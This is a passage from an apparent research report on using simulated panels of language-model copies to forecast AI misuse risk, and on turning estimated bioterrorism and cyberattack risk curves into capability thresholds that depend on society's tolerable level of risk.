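Feedback made the misunderstanding worse. In the Claude panel's first round, one panellist used the intended reading and answered $575,000. The summary reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. That panellist then described itself as an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000, so the panel converged by losing the only answer based on the intended reading. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the panellist in the same position kept its figure and explained that the others might be including victims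 who did not pay. A human facilitator who read that comment could have corrected the question before the next round.

### What agreement among copies can show

Five copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Adding more copies barely helps, as with human experts who share an error. If each copy is typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of five is still typically off by about 19 points.

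Giving copies of a model different roles does little to make them independent. On the ransom scenario's questions, first-round answers differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models in the same role. After feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. An organiser who looked only at one model's final answers would see near-unanimity and miss most of the disagreement.

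Agreement among copies of a model shows that an answer is repeatable and doesn't depend on the role the model plays, but not that the answer is right or that informed people would agree with it. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between models, rather than the final spread, as signs of uncertainty.

Simulated panels may be most useful before a human study begins. For a few dollars, organisers could run their questionnaire through several models and look for questions that produce two clusters of answers. The ransom question would have shown this pattern, and the organisers could have reworded it before nine people answered it at five levels of ability.

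### From a risk curve to a threshold

Finding a threshold from a panel's curve also requires R, the highest risk that society will tolerate. If r(c) is the estimated risk from a model with ability c, the threshold is the lowest c at which r(c) reaches R.

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters' median estimate of the annual risk of a large outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. Drawing straight lines between these points gives the following example thresholds.

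| Highest tolerable annual risk | Threshold: novices who succeed with AI |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | None, because the risk is already higher at 5% |
| 0.4% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 15% |
| 1.0% | About 38% |

Doubling the tolerable risk from 0.5% to 1% more than doubles the success rate at which a developer would have to act. No trial or forecast can determine which risk is tolerable. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, a risk of 0.5% a year would mean 500 deaths a year on average, and 1% would mean 1,000. Someone has to decide whether the benefits of the models justify those deaths, and the people who gain from the models may not be the ones who would die. Expertise in biology or AI doesn't settle this question, and Schuett and colleagues' respondents were lukewarm about basing risk thresholds on expert surveys.

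Other industries have made such choices. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can't derive that limit from a design, only estimate whether the design meets it. Aviation has a long record of flights and failures to check those estimates against.

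Choosing R also means deciding whose curve to use. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. At least a quarter of the forecasters therefore put the risk above a limit of 0.5%, even without assuming any improvement in AI. A regulator could follow the median, or more cautiously, act whenever a quarter of the experts put the risk above the limit. The choice between these rules is again a question of values.

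The cyber pilot has the same problem. If regulators decided that no model should give the attackers more than a 50% chance of success, group A's estimates would put the threshold at puzzles that take the fastest team a little over three hours. Group B's estimates never reach 50%, so even a model that solved the hardest puzzle in the study would not reach the threshold. Averaging the two groups' curves gives a threshold of just over four hours, which neither group's reasoning supports.

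Safeguards also change the estimated risk at a given level of capability. In the epidemic study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic genetic material. Under a limit of 0.5%, this capability would be acceptable only with these measures. The threshold would then mark where safeguards become necessary, not where development must stop. However, the compulsory checks are a legal requirement, so a developer could not meet the limit alone.

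Even the choice of unit for R involves a value judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that two specified improvements in AI would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year if nobody added safeguards. Righetti equated this with about $100 billion, the level of "severe harm" that the report attributes to OpenAI's safety framework. This implies a value of roughly $8 million per life. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates came to about 6,000 additional deaths, or $50 billion at the same rate. Whether the improvements reach the $100 billion level therefore depends on whose estimate one accepts and on the value placed on a life.
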